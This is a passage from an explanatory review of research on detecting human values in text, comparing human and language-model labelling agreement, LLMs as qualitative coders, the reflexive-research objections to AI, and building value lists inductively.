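In the study, the fine-tuned model was on average 0.76 points from the consensus, while a single person was 1.11 points from the average of the others. The model's advantage was largest for humility (0.97 against 1.62), where people disagreed most, and close to zero for personal security (0.40 against 0.41), where they disagreed least.

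A model can have a low error on a rare value without ever detecting it. People gave dominance an average rating of 0.47 in posts that GPT-4o had scored highly for it and 0.37 in the others. A system that answered 0 for every post would be off by about 0.4 points, which is less than the fine-tuned model's error of 0.57 and a single person's 0.65.

Rank correlation has different problems, which Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. If two people each give one value a 1 and the rest a 0, but choose different values, their correlation is about −0.06, even though they agree on 17 of the 19 values. If both give every value a 0, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the post is left out of the average. The 0.201 figure therefore understates how much people agree, so the researchers recommend using the correlations only to compare methods.

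Even that comparison may be unfair to people. A random forest can predict fractions, so it can give all 19 values different scores, whereas people leave many values tied at 0. Suppose one reader sees only caring in a post. A second reader's correlation with the first is 1 if they also mark only caring, but −0.06 if they mark only dependability. A system that ranks all 19 values gets 0.39 if it puts caring first, and still gets 0.30 if it puts caring third. The effect on the real data is probably smaller, because readers often see several values in a post.

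The fine-tuned model is therefore useful for estimating how a group of American readers would rate a post on average. It is better for this than asking one person, and perhaps as good as asking a small panel. The results do not show that it understands the posts better than people do.

### The same posts with a different measure

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used GPT-4o without fine-tuning to rank people's X feeds by the values each person chose. The prompt contained definitions of the 19 values and two posts that the researchers had scored. The model also received any images in a post.

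GPT-4o's scores were checked against human ratings of 4,562 of Epstein and colleagues' posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's scores were 0.95 points from the average rating, while a single person's were 1.07 points from the average of the others. GPT-4o did at least as well as a person on all values except stimulation, hedonism and achievement, where it was behind by at most 0.21.

On largely the same posts, a prompted GPT-4o did worse than a person by rank correlation but better by average error. The two prompts were different, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But cautious scores near the middle of people's ratings also keep average error low, so this measure would favour the model even with identical prompts.

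Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also showed 141 people two feeds of posts from their own timeline, one in X's order and one ranked by the scores for a value that mattered to them. When asked which feed contained more of that value, people chose the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They chose it every time for nature and in 90% of trials for caring, but in only 47% for interpersonal conformity.

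This result is encouraging for feed ranking, but it doesn't require accurate labels for individual posts. The system chose the top 20 of about 270 posts, and a feed can clearly be about caring even if several of those posts are not.

### Why do the agreement figures differ so much?

Some other studies report much higher agreement. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, annotators had a guide with definitions and examples. Their agreement with the label that two language models had chosen had a kappa of .756, compared with .582 for agreement between two people.

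As with the fine-tuned GPT-4o, people agreed with the machine label more than with each other. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Each person matched the machine label on 78% of texts. If two people do this independently, both will match it on 0.78 × 0.78, or 61%, of texts, which is almost exactly the observed share. They agreed on a different value in only about 1% of texts. Any label close to the centre of people's readings, whether from a model or a vote, will agree with each person more than the people agree with each other.

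Two further studies tested labelling systems on text that language models wrote. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, built ValueJudge, a system that finds values in dialogue. One model identifies which of ten values are present, and a larger one labels the text as encouraging, discouraging or neutral towards each value. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 when they also judged the stance. ValueJudge's agreement with human annotators was lower, at about 0.62 on 240 examples.

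In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) collected three annotations for each of 200 answers to everyday and moral dilemmas. The annotators agreed only moderately on which values were present, with a Fleiss' kappa of .415 (this measure extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators). The researchers then scored labelling systems against the majority annotation. FULCRA, a model that predicts a profile of Schwartz values, had an F1 of .806, but only on the 91 answers for which it had matching output. A system based on DeBERTa scored .629 on all 200, so the two scores do not show which system is better.

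| Study | Labels | Texts | Aggregation | Metric | People with people | Machine with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 0–6 for each of 19 values | X posts, selected to include rare values | None: each person separately | Rank correlation | 0.201 | 0.165 zero-shot, 0.294 fine-tuned |
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | 0–6 for each of 19 values | 4,562 of the same posts | Average of at least four people | Average error (lower is better) | 1.07 | 0.95 |
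| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | One of ten values | Russian texts on which two models agreed | None: each person separately | Cohen's kappa | .582 | .756 |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Presence and stance for ten values | Text of the kind that language models write in dialogue | Two annotators for the human figures | Cohen's kappa | 0.75 and 0.81 | About 0.62 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Presence of ten values | Language models' answers to dilemmas | Majority of three annotations | Fleiss' kappa for people, F1 for systems | .415 | .806 on 91 answers, .629 on 200 |

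A difference in any column can change the result, even if the system is no better or worse at recognising values. Choosing one of ten values is simpler than rating 19, and texts on which two models already agree are unusually clear. A majority label hides disagreement among the people who labelled the text. The choice of metric can even reverse the ranking of people and machines, as it did for GPT-4o. It is therefore safest to compare the last two columns of the same row, provided that both figures use the same metric.

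Two systems can also label the same texts very differently. In a wider set of answers, Chetvergov and colleagues found that FULCRA assigned several values to 96% of them, while a system based on ValueLlama found no value in 47%. Each system chose the same top value as a DeBERTa classifier in less than a third of cases. A researcher measuring how common a value is would get very different estimates from the two systems.

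### Can a model tell when people will disagree?

A useful model should be less certain about texts that readers disagree on. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) tested whether models are, using the arguments from the 2023 competition and two collections of posts labelled for moral foundations, a different list that includes care, fairness and loyalty.

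Falk and Lapesa first looked for features of a text that predict disagreement, such as length, readability, emotional tone and irony. These features explained 18% of the variation in disagreement for the moral labels on Twitter posts and about 10% for those on Reddit posts, but only 3% for the value labels on arguments. Most of that 3% came from complexity, since people disagreed more about longer and harder texts. Falk and Lapesa suggest that the figure is lower for the arguments because they were better written and their annotators had stricter instructions. The remaining variation must come from what the arguments mean, who the annotators were and plain mistakes. The data contain no information about the annotators, so the study can't separate these causes.

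The researchers then trained some models on majority labels and others on soft labels. If two of three annotators see tradition in an argument, a majority label marks tradition as present, just as it would if all three had seen it, while a soft label gives it a value of two thirds. RoBERTa trained on soft labels matched the spread of human answers better than models trained on majority labels, and better than Flan-T5, an older instruction-following language model.

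Soft labels are rough here because three annotators can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a single careless answer looks like a minority reading. A model trained on soft labels could still pass contested arguments to a human reader and label the rest itself. For that use, *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) reports the best results from models trained directly to identify which arguments that appeal to values are subjective.

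Adjusting the instructions can also improve agreement. *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) compared different language models, prompts and instruction languages on non-English posts. The models interpreted the values differently, but repeatedly revising the prompts and setting rules for when experts should check a label brought the labels closer to those of experts. The researchers then used the labels to train a smaller encoder that can process many more posts.

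Milkova and Rudnev use "calibration" to mean revising a prompt until the model reproduces the experts' labels, which adapts the model to one group's reading. Epstein and colleagues' calibration questions instead adapt a model to individual readers. Milkova and Rudnev's method suits researchers who take the experts' definitions as the standard, but higher agreement with experts does not mean that ordinary readers would agree more with the model.

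In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) also compared a language model's labels with experts' labels, but they explicitly chose not to treat the experts' labels as ground truth. A disagreement is then a reason to reread the post, because either the model's label or the experts' may be the better one.

### Do the labels match what writers say about themselves?

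Agreement among readers does not show what the writer values. Some researchers instruct labellers not to make inferences about the writer. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), a study of AI-generated debates, prompts its labelling model to label only the values in the text and adds: "Do not infer the speaker's private beliefs." Researchers who do want to learn about writers usually check their text scores against a questionnaire.

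The main evidence of this kind still comes from word counts. Ponizovskiy and colleagues developed and tested their value dictionary on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. They found the weak correlations mentioned earlier, about 0.1 to 0.4 for most values.

Correlations of this size are of little use for judging any one person. If both scores are normally distributed and their correlation is 0.1, someone in the top half for benevolence on the questionnaire has a 53% chance of also being in the top half on the text score, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.4, the chance is 63%. With the average correlations for Fischer and colleagues' autobiographical stories, it is between 52% and 54%.

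Measurement error accounts for part of the gap. A short text is a small sample of what someone writes, and questionnaire answers vary from one occasion to the next. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the text score had a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.30. Collecting more text from each person would reduce the random error, but it would not help if people consistently write about things other than what matters most to them.

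The questionnaire may also be a poor standard. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, compared the language, questionnaire answers and behaviour of 767 people, and then studied the status updates of more than 130,000 Facebook users. They argue that questionnaires give an inadequate picture of people's values and that the usual measures are only weakly related to everyday behaviour. If so, a low correlation with the questionnaire does not show whether the text score is right. Checking that requires a third measure, such as what people do.

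Language models can recognise a value that no word in the text names, so they may detect writers' values better than word lists do. The studies in the table above do not test this, because they did not ask the writers about their values, and two of them used text that no person wrote. Zhu and colleagues' comparison with questionnaires does not test it either, because GPT-4 wrote the opinions.

Chetvergov and colleagues tested five labelling systems on Value Portrait, a collection of 104 social situations with five possible responses each, which links the responses to the value profiles of human respondents. They compared these links with the values that the systems found in the wording of the responses. The median correlations were close to zero for every system. The values a system finds in a text can therefore differ greatly from the values of the people the text appeals to. The comparison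 doesn't test whether writing reveals a writer's values, because the respondents had not written the responses.

Researchers nevertheless use classifiers to build value profiles of writers. According to Epstein and colleagues, van der Meer and colleagues (2023) built profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments and found that differences between users' profiles were associated with how much they disagreed. The profiles therefore contain some real information about the users. But people who take part in different discussions would also have different profiles, even if they held the same values, because arguments vary by topic.

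A questionnaire is also an indirect check on a label, because it asks what matters to a person in general, not which value they meant to express in a particular post. Asking writers what they meant would test the label more directly, although readers could still reasonably find something in a post that its writer did not intend.

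## How well do language models work as qualitative coders?

Most of the systems described so far apply a version of Schwartz's list to texts from many sources. Researchers who interview people or collect open survey answers more often write a codebook for one study, then read every answer and mark which codes apply. Deductive coding uses a codebook written before the reading starts, so a language model can apply it in place of a person or alongside one. Inductive coding, in which researchers develop the categories as they read, raises different problems.

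Models given a tested codebook often reach moderate to substantial agreement with human coders, and in one blind test an expert chose the models' codes about as often as the human coders'. But the main studies coded material from teaching, physics, law and comments on research papers, and none of them coded values.

### Coding one interview answer

In an invented example, a researcher with a codebook of three values asks people in a small town why they have stayed. One woman explains why she turned down a job in the city: "The pay was much better, I'll admit. But Mum's on her own now, and someone has to be around. And here nobody tells me how to run my day."

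| Code | Apply when the speaker's reason is | Do not apply when |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | The welfare of family or friends | The speaker only mentions a relative |
| Independence | Deciding for oneself what to do | The speaker only says that they work alone |
| Wealth | Having money or possessions | (no rule yet) |

She could then proceed as follows:

1. She writes a prompt that contains the codebook and a few coded examples. It asks the model for a yes or no on each code, and for the words in the answer that support each yes.
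2. In a pilot, the model and two people separately code the same small set of answers. For this one, the model marks all three codes, while both people mark only caring and independence.
3. She compares the labels and reads the disagreements. The model gave "the pay was much better" as its evidence for wealth, so it counted a benefit that the speaker had given up. The codebook didn't rule this out.
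4. She adds a rule that wealth does not apply when the speaker turns the money down, then repeats the pilot with new answers until agreement is good enough.
5. She runs the model on all the interviews, with the same model version, prompt and settings throughout.
6. For the audit, people code a random sample of the answers without seeing the model's labels. The sample includes answers to which the model gave no code, since otherwise nobody would notice what it had missed. She also searches the transcripts for the words that the model quoted.

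The auditors should work without seeing the model's labels, which can influence them. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) cites an experiment in which annotators who saw a model's suggestions labelled subjective texts differently. Scoring the model against such labels makes it look better than it is.

Step 4 changes what the code measures as well as the agreement score. The woman admits that money matters to her, so the model's reading was defensible. Under the new rule, the code counts only values that won out over others, and researchers would have to state this when reporting the study. "Someone has to be around" may express duty as much as affection, but the codebook has no code for duty, so neither the model nor the human coders can report it.

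### How far can a pilot be trusted?

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, turned a similar procedure into a framework named Smart Coder and tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each of 72 transcripts of interviews with mathematics teachers, the model scored four mathematical themes from 0 (no evidence) to 2 (explicit evidence). The researchers compared its scores with those that two experts had agreed on.

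The researchers set aside 12 transcripts for development and used five of them for the pilot. A prompt passed if its kappa was above 0.61, a conventional boundary for "substantial" agreement. Four of the five candidate prompts matched the experts on 90% of scores, with a kappa of 0.74, and one matched on 80%, with a kappa of 0.55. Five transcripts with four themes each give only 20 scores, so the prompt that failed matched the experts on just two fewer scores than the prompts that passed.

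On the other 60 transcripts, the chosen prompt matched the experts on 76% of scores and its kappa was 0.49, well below the threshold it had passed. Chance could explain much of the drop. A prompt that is right 76% of the time, with independent errors, will match at least 18 of 20 scores about one time in nine. A pilot this small can reveal an unclear rule but is too small to establish how accurate the full run will be.

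Tang and colleagues also tested a prompt that required the model to find the relevant text, compare it with the definition, judge how strong the evidence was, and only then choose a score. These steps raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60 with the revised instructions but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 with the original ones, so careful reasoning evidently doesn't help when the instructions are unclear.

Running the model ten times and taking the majority vote made less difference. It raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.53 with the revised prompt and lowered it from 0.43 to 0.37 with the original. A model can repeat the same mistake ten times, so a unanimous vote doesn't show that a code is right. A split vote is more useful because it identifies a decision that a person should check.

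Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, show how much a model's agreement with human coders depends on the code. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to code 204 segments of discussions among physics students, asking about one theme and one segment at a time. The best set-up's agreement with the consensus of two human coders had a kappa of 0.70 for physics concepts, 0.60 for engineering design and 0.55 for metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Students tend to name physics concepts outright, but readers often have to infer metacognition, as they do many values.

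These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Borse and colleagues raised kappa by an average of 0.14 by improving the prompts and adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, but they warn that the settings may fit their own data too closely. Unlike Tang and colleagues, who used 60 transcripts for this kind of check, they did not test the settings on new discussions.

### A blind test of people and models

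Tang and Borse and their colleagues treat human consensus as the correct answer, even where a model's code might be better. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested this assumption by asking an expert to compare codes without knowing whether a person or a model had assigned them.

The texts were 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had written to an AI assistant. The codebook had 72 codes for what the teachers were doing or asking for, such as grading, unit planning or support for pupils at different levels. A message could have any number of codes, and people assigned 1.5 on average. The three human coders had training in education, practised together in three rounds and recorded how to handle borderline cases. Five models received the same codebook, with definitions that the human coders had written.

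Liu and colleagues measured agreement on a message as the number of codes that two coders shared, divided by the number that either assigned. If a person chooses grading and unit planning, and a model chooses grading and feedback, they share one code out of three, so their overlap is 0.33. Like F1, this measure ignores the many codes that neither coder chose.

Mean overlap was 0.30 between models and people, compared with 0.52 between people, although the second figure comes from only about 285 messages that several people coded. By the usual standard, the models did much worse than a second human coder would.

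The expert, who had a doctorate in education and had taught in schools, then judged 855 pairs of code sets. Each pair was for one message and was shown in random order, without the coders' names. The expert could prefer either set, or call both or neither adequate. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert preferred one set in 515 of these, choosing the person's in 265 (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the human share is 47% to 56%, which rules out a large overall preference for either side but not a small one.

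The near tie is an average over models of very different quality.

| Model | Mean overlap with people | Decided pairs in which the expert preferred the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The top three models alone would have won about 55% of the decided pairs, and the bottom two alone about 39%. GPT-4o did badly partly because it gave no code to 41% of messages, compared with 2% for people.

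Liu and colleagues also ranked all eight coders with a Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the decided pairs to give each coder a strength s. The probability that the expert prefers coder A to coder B is then 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)). Claude Opus had a strength of 0.351, slightly above the best human coder (0.288) and far above GPT-4o (−0.524). These strengths imply that the expert would prefer Claude Opus to the best human coder 52% of the time, which is practically a tie, and to GPT-4o 71% of the time.

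The paper's title is a little too strong, however. The three models that agreed most with people were also the expert's top three, so agreement did help to tell good models from bad ones. But it was misleading for comparing models with people, because the human coders had discussed difficult cases with one another, which raises their agreement whether or not the habits they settled on are good ones. The models also tended to code alike, with an overlap of 0.37 to 0.68. Even when all five models assigned the same code, people had assigned it only 63% of the time.

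### Four patterns among the codes

To compare individual codes, Liu and colleagues looked at pairs of code sets in which only one set contained a given code. They counted how often the expert endorsed the code when a person had applied it and when a model had. They found four patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Overlap | Endorsed when a person applied it | Endorsed when a model applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
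| People and models agree, and the expert rates them equally | Special education | 0.53 between people and models | 64% | 64% |
| People agree with one another, but the expert prefers the models' use | English language skills | 0.48 between people | 30% | 61% |
| People and models disagree, and the expert prefers the models' use | Inquiry and deep questions | 0.15 between people and models | 23% | 65% |
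| People and models disagree, and the expert prefers people's use | Tiered scaffolding (help adjusted to pupils' levels) | Low between people and models | 86% | 27% |

The code "English language skills" is the most awkward case for checking coders by measuring their agreement. The expert thought that both coders applied it too rarely. No agreement statistic could have revealed this, because they left it out of the same messages, and such agreement is normally taken as a sign of reliable coding.

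The models made the opposite error with tiered scaffolding, applying the code where the expert saw no reason to. Codes like this depend on the teacher's purpose, which may not be clear from the message. Of the 72 codes, Liu and colleagues conclude that 15 need a human coder and 12 would be better left to models. They consider another six suitable for automation and 16 suitable for models with human checks, which leaves 23 unclassified.

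These recommendations are based on little evidence. The typical code had only 18 contested pairs. If they were evenly divided between people and models, each percentage would come from nine judgements, and changing one would move it by 11 points. The expert also compared whole sets of codes, so the other codes in a set could raise or lower a code's percentage.

The greatest weakness is that a single expert made all the judgements. Another expert might have sided with the human coders on English language skills, and nobody measured whether this expert would make the same choices twice. An expert who likes fuller descriptions would favour models that assign more codes, and the three best models assigned more codes per message than people did. Liu and colleagues accept that their result shows only that agreement and quality can diverge, not that the human coders were wrong. Two of the seven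 authors work for a company, Colleague AI, which gives them a possible commercial interest.

The codes describe teaching, so the study bears on values only by analogy. Teachers usually mention grading when they do it, while a value is often an unstated reason, so values seem more like tiered scaffolding, where the expert trusted people. But recognising inquiry and deep questions also takes some inference, and there the expert trusted the models. Researchers could still apply the study's method to values by giving several experts two sets of labels, without saying who made them, and asking which set fits the text better.

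### Why results range from poor to nearly perfect

Haman reports the most favourable figures. His benchmark, ContentBench, tests whether cheap models can sort 1,000 short posts about academic papers into praise, criticism, sarcastic criticism, questions and statements about procedure. The best of the 59 models chose the reference label for 97% to nearly 100% of the posts, and could code 50,000 posts for one to five dollars. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early version of ChatGPT, chose the reference label for 80% of the posts in the half of the dataset that includes all five categories. Haman reasonably concludes that readers may no longer learn much about current models from studies that tested only GPT-3.5.

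But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and the same two models and Claude Opus 4.1 supplied the reference labels. Haman kept a post only if all three gave it the same label, then checked the labels himself. As with the Russian texts on which two models had agreed, this leaves out posts that readers would disagree about. Seven of the ten best models also come from Google or OpenAI, whose larger models wrote the posts, and this may have helped them. Haman describes the results as agreement on clearly classifiable posts and does not claim that the models match trained human coders.

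Sarcasm remained difficult for many models. On average, the 59 models found only 52% of the sarcastic posts in the balanced half, compared with over 90% for every other category. Missing sarcasm matters when coding values, since a sarcastic speaker may praise a value in order to mock it. Researchers may not be allowed to send confidential interviews to an outside company. Llama 3.2 3B is small enough to run on an ordinary computer instead, but it recognised only 4% of a harder set of sarcastic posts.

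In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) found much lower accuracy using texts and labels from earlier research. They chose five codes from each of four collections: classroom dialogue, human rights cases, answers about music, and medical abstracts. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini coded each excerpt separately, then argued for up to three rounds about any they had coded differently. When the copies agreed, they wrote a new rule for similar cases. Both then coded everything again.

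The two copies of the model agreed almost completely, with a kappa above 0.85 for every code. Their F1 against the reference labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, with an average of 0.68. Kim and Mitchell had removed cases to balance the data before scoring. If this left equal numbers of excerpts with and without each code, always answering yes would score 0.67, about the same as the average. Two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so they can agree closely and still be wrong. A second copy therefore can't serve as the second coder in a reliability check, where two people with different backgrounds may notice each other's mistakes.

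Accuracy averaged 0.60 on the cases that the copies disagreed about or called undecidable, so a researcher with limited time should check those first. Longer discussions, and discussions that ended without agreement, were associated with higher accuracy in the second round of coding. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguing about borderline cases clarifies what a code includes. But the evidence is only a correlation, and codes that provoke long arguments may differ in other ways. The copies rarely asked each other questions, and sometimes repeated an earlier argument in nearly the same words.

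Kim and Mitchell found that accuracy was higher for codes with short definitions. This is weak evidence for shortening codebooks, because the study compared different codes, not short and long definitions of the same code. Its example of a long definition, the right to a fair trial, is also a more complicated idea than its example of a short one, the ban on torture. Kim and Mitchell tried to adjust for complexity, but it is hard to separate from length with only 20 codes. Tang and colleagues did compare prompts for the same codes, and found that more careful instructions helped.

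Across these studies, models did best when the text stated what the code described and when the researchers had removed ambiguous cases. Researchers applying a new value codebook to real interviews have neither advantage. Haman's review cites a study by Goodall and colleagues (2026) in which models fell far short of dependable accuracy on ethnographic texts, even for features that people agreed on strongly. Average accuracy can also hide errors that are more common for some groups of speakers, and these errors can distort a study's later comparisons.

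### Is interpretation something to reproduce?

All these studies assume that some codes are better than others and that a good coder, human or machine, should find the better ones. Many qualitative researchers reject this assumption for their own work. In reflexive thematic analysis, an approach developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, researchers interpret what people say from their own position and examine how that position shapes their interpretation. Glessmer (2026) quotes Braun and Clarke as writing that reflexive approaches "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate".

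In the invented interview, a researcher who has looked after a parent might dwell on "someone has to be around" and ask why the woman did not say "I want to be around". Another might notice that the woman mentions the money first, as if she had to excuse her choice. The two researchers would write different analyses, and a low kappa between them would not mean that either had failed. A model could reproduce the first researcher's codes without reproducing her analysis, which includes an account of how she came to read the sentence as she did.

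In December 2025, Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and two colleagues published *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. They argue that reflexive analysis needs a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", so generative AI does not fit the method. Glessmer summarises their three grounds: generative AI can't make meaning, qualitative research should be done by humans, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter out toxic content. The letter rules out AI in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding, which researchers might be most tempted to hand over.

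Better models would not answer the methodological part of this objection. If the purpose of coding is for a particular person to think through the material, a machine can't do that for them, however good its codes are. But the methodological objection applies only to research with that purpose. A study that reports how many interviewees gave caring as a reason for staying makes a claim that other people should be able to check, so agreement between coders is relevant. The objection about environmental and social harm applies to both kinds of study.

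De Paoli (2025) gives the most detailed reply to the objection that models lack understanding, in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*. He follows Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of what they can do. De Paoli proposes asking whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He adds that nobody can observe understanding directly in other people either, so the claim that a model lacks it does not settle whether its analysis is good.

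De Paoli also repeated part of an experiment from another paper led by Jowsey. In that experiment, Microsoft's Copilot received all the interviews from a study of parents and health practitioners, along with one long prompt for the entire analysis. It returned eight quotations, seven invented and one altered. De Paoli gave GPT-4o the same material in smaller portions and one task at a time. He checked 21 of the 273 quotations it extracted and traced all 21 to the interviews.

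This is good evidence that the original set-up caused many of the failures, though finding no invented quotations in a sample of 21 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. De Paoli also counted four quotations in which the model had left out words. In one he prints, the model joined two parts of a sentence about childcare without marking the gap, which slightly changes what the speaker seems to say. An exact text search during the audit would catch this.

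With his experiment, De Paoli answers the claim that models can't produce a usable analysis, but not the objection about method. Being "close enough to a human analyst" is a standard of reproduction, and reflexive researchers say their work has no such standard. He could reply that the letter goes beyond reflexive work, since he quotes its claim that qualitative research in general "should remain a distinctly human practice". That broader claim needs a separate argument for studies that use a fixed codebook and already test agreement.

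Other replies take a middle position. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that complete rejection could isolate qualitative research and stop its methods from developing, and call for critical engagement instead. *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* (2026) objects that generative AI is not a single method, so one verdict can't cover every use. In *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Times Higher Education), the founder of an AI platform for qualitative research reports that thousands of researchers already use such tools reflexively. That shows demand, but the founder has a commercial interest, and use of a tool does not show that it suits the method.

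Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and the environment, but separates analysis led by AI from work in which people keep authority over the interpretation. The researcher in the invented example might code all the interviews herself, then ask a model for passages that contradict her reading. She would still decide what those passages mean, although the letter would exclude even this use. If the model's choice of passages changed what she noticed, as the suggestions did for the annotators in the experiment that Haman cites, she would have less authority than it seems. Writing down her own reading first would at least let her see what had changed.

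## Can values be found without a preset list?

In the small-town interview, neither the human coders nor the model could report duty, because the codebook had no code for it. Every fixed list has this limit. In *Values in Words*, Boyd and colleagues point out that people might say their guiding value is to "be a good mother", which Schwartz's survey cannot record in their own words.

Instead of starting with a preset list, researchers can code the texts inductively and build the list from them, though the list still depends on the researchers' choices.

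### How a list grows out of texts

Suppose the researcher in the small town drops her codebook and starts again from the interviews.

1. She, or a model, gives every value in an answer a short name. For "someone has to be around", one reader might write "duty to parents" and another "looking after family". Her instructions also decide whether values that the speaker only implies should count.
2. She merges names that mean the same thing. "Looking after family" and "caring for relatives" are an easy case, but adding "duty to parents" would treat obligation and affection as one value. Software can suggest merges by turning each name into a list of numbers, an embedding, that places similar names close together. Opposites such as "freedom" and "control" can also end up close together, because people use them in similar sentences.
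3. She sorts the names into groups and decides how many groups to have. With three groups, caring for a parent and helping the neighbours may fall together, while with ten they may not.
4. She names the groups. "Care", "obligation" and "family" might all fit the same answers, and most readers of her study will see only the name.
5. She checks the list against the interviews. Colleagues will probably agree with her more often if she asks whether "care" suits an answer than if she asks them to name the value themselves.

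### Sixteen themes from 767 essays

Boyd and colleagues applied this approach before large language models existed. They asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about what they had done in the past week. The same people also rated the 57 items of Schwartz's survey.

The researchers used software to find words that tended to occur in the same essays, ignoring rare words and function words such as "the". This gave them 16 value themes and 27 behaviour themes. One value theme includes "honest", "trust", "lie" and "truth". A person's score on a theme is the percentage of words in their essay that belong to it.

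The themes matched the survey only weakly. People who wrote about religion tended to score higher on tradition, but half of the themes, including work, did not reach a correlation of 0.1 with any of Schwartz's ten values. Boyd and colleagues conclude that the values people describe differ from his list. The weak correlations alone don't prove this, because the dictionary that Ponizovskiy and colleagues designed to measure Schwartz's values also matched questionnaires only weakly.

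The open themes did better in the comparison with behaviour. They correlated at 0.1 or higher with 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the survey scores did so with only six. Having 16 themes instead of ten values gives more chances of a match, but in a sample of this size, luck would produce only two or three such correlations among all 432 pairs of themes. Shared wording is a more serious problem. For instance, "friend" belongs to one value theme and two behaviour themes, so people who often use it score higher on all three. The open themes still did better than the survey when the researchers repeated the analysis on Facebook updates and removed shared words from the behaviour themes. But the value and behaviour scores came from the same updates, so a person's favourite topics could still produce correlations between them.

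Boyd and colleagues also describe one participant whose survey scores they found uninformative. This person's essay scored 4.76% for work and 5.95% for growth, compared with averages of 1.10% and 2.48%. But the essay has only 84 words, so these scores represent only four and five words. The work words are evidently "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one in "hoping for the best". The growth words are "life" and "live", in phrases such as "a healthy and normal life". The survey, which placed power far below the person's other values, was arguably more informative.

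### Two groups build lists from the same opinions

*What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) describes Axies, a method for listing the values relevant to one context, such as a particular policy decision. People name the values because they can recognise, for example, that "hoping for the best" is not about work. They can't read 60,000 opinions, so software chooses which ones they read.

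The method was tested on 59,461 opinions about lifting Covid-19 restrictions in the Netherlands and 3,221 about energy policy in a Dutch municipality, all machine-translated into English. There were two groups of three annotators, and each group listed values for both contexts. Each annotator first worked alone, naming values and adding keywords. At each step, the software showed the opinion that differed most in meaning from those the group had seen and from the values the annotator had named, so unusual views came up early. Annotators stopped when new opinions no longer changed their lists, after about 70 minutes on average.

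The three members of each group then met to combine their lists. The software showed them the two most similar values, and they decided whether to merge them, reword them or leave them alone. They repeated this with other pairs for nearly two hours. For Covid-19, the six annotators had named a total of 67 values, which the two groups reduced to lists of 11 and 9. For energy, they reduced 77 values to lists of 14 and 13. The final lists therefore depend largely on which values the three members of each group agreed to treat as the same.

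To compare the two groups' lists, Liscio and colleagues had crowdworkers label 100 opinions per context with each list. Every value in one list shared at least one opinion with a value in the other, and the researchers call the lists consistent but not identical. However, one shared opinion is weak evidence that two values match. "Economic prosperity" and "economic security" clearly correspond, but matching "planning for rainy days" with "technical reliability" takes some interpretation.

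The crowdworkers also labelled the opinions with Schwartz's ten values. They assigned values from the Axies lists more often than Schwartz's and agreed on them more, although agreement was low with every list. For Covid-19, the Axies lists were about as long as Schwartz's, so length can't explain the difference. People probably find it easier to recognise "landscape preservation" in an opinion about energy than to recognise universalism.

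Some entries, such as "feasibility", "inevitability" and "distrust", are hard to see as values. "Distrust" refers to the view that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf, and crowdworkers found it the least clear entry. The annotators checked their lists against Schwartz's description of values, but Liscio and colleagues had deliberately left out his requirement that values hold across situations. An Axies list therefore shows what people care about in one decision, which may differ from what they value in general. The researchers did not test the method without the software, so it is unclear how much the software helped.

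### When a model names the values

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, used a language model to name the values in people's conversations with Claude. They started with 700,000 conversations and kept the 308,210 in which the answers required judgement and were not mainly factual. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in each conversation in one to four words, separately for the user and the assistant.

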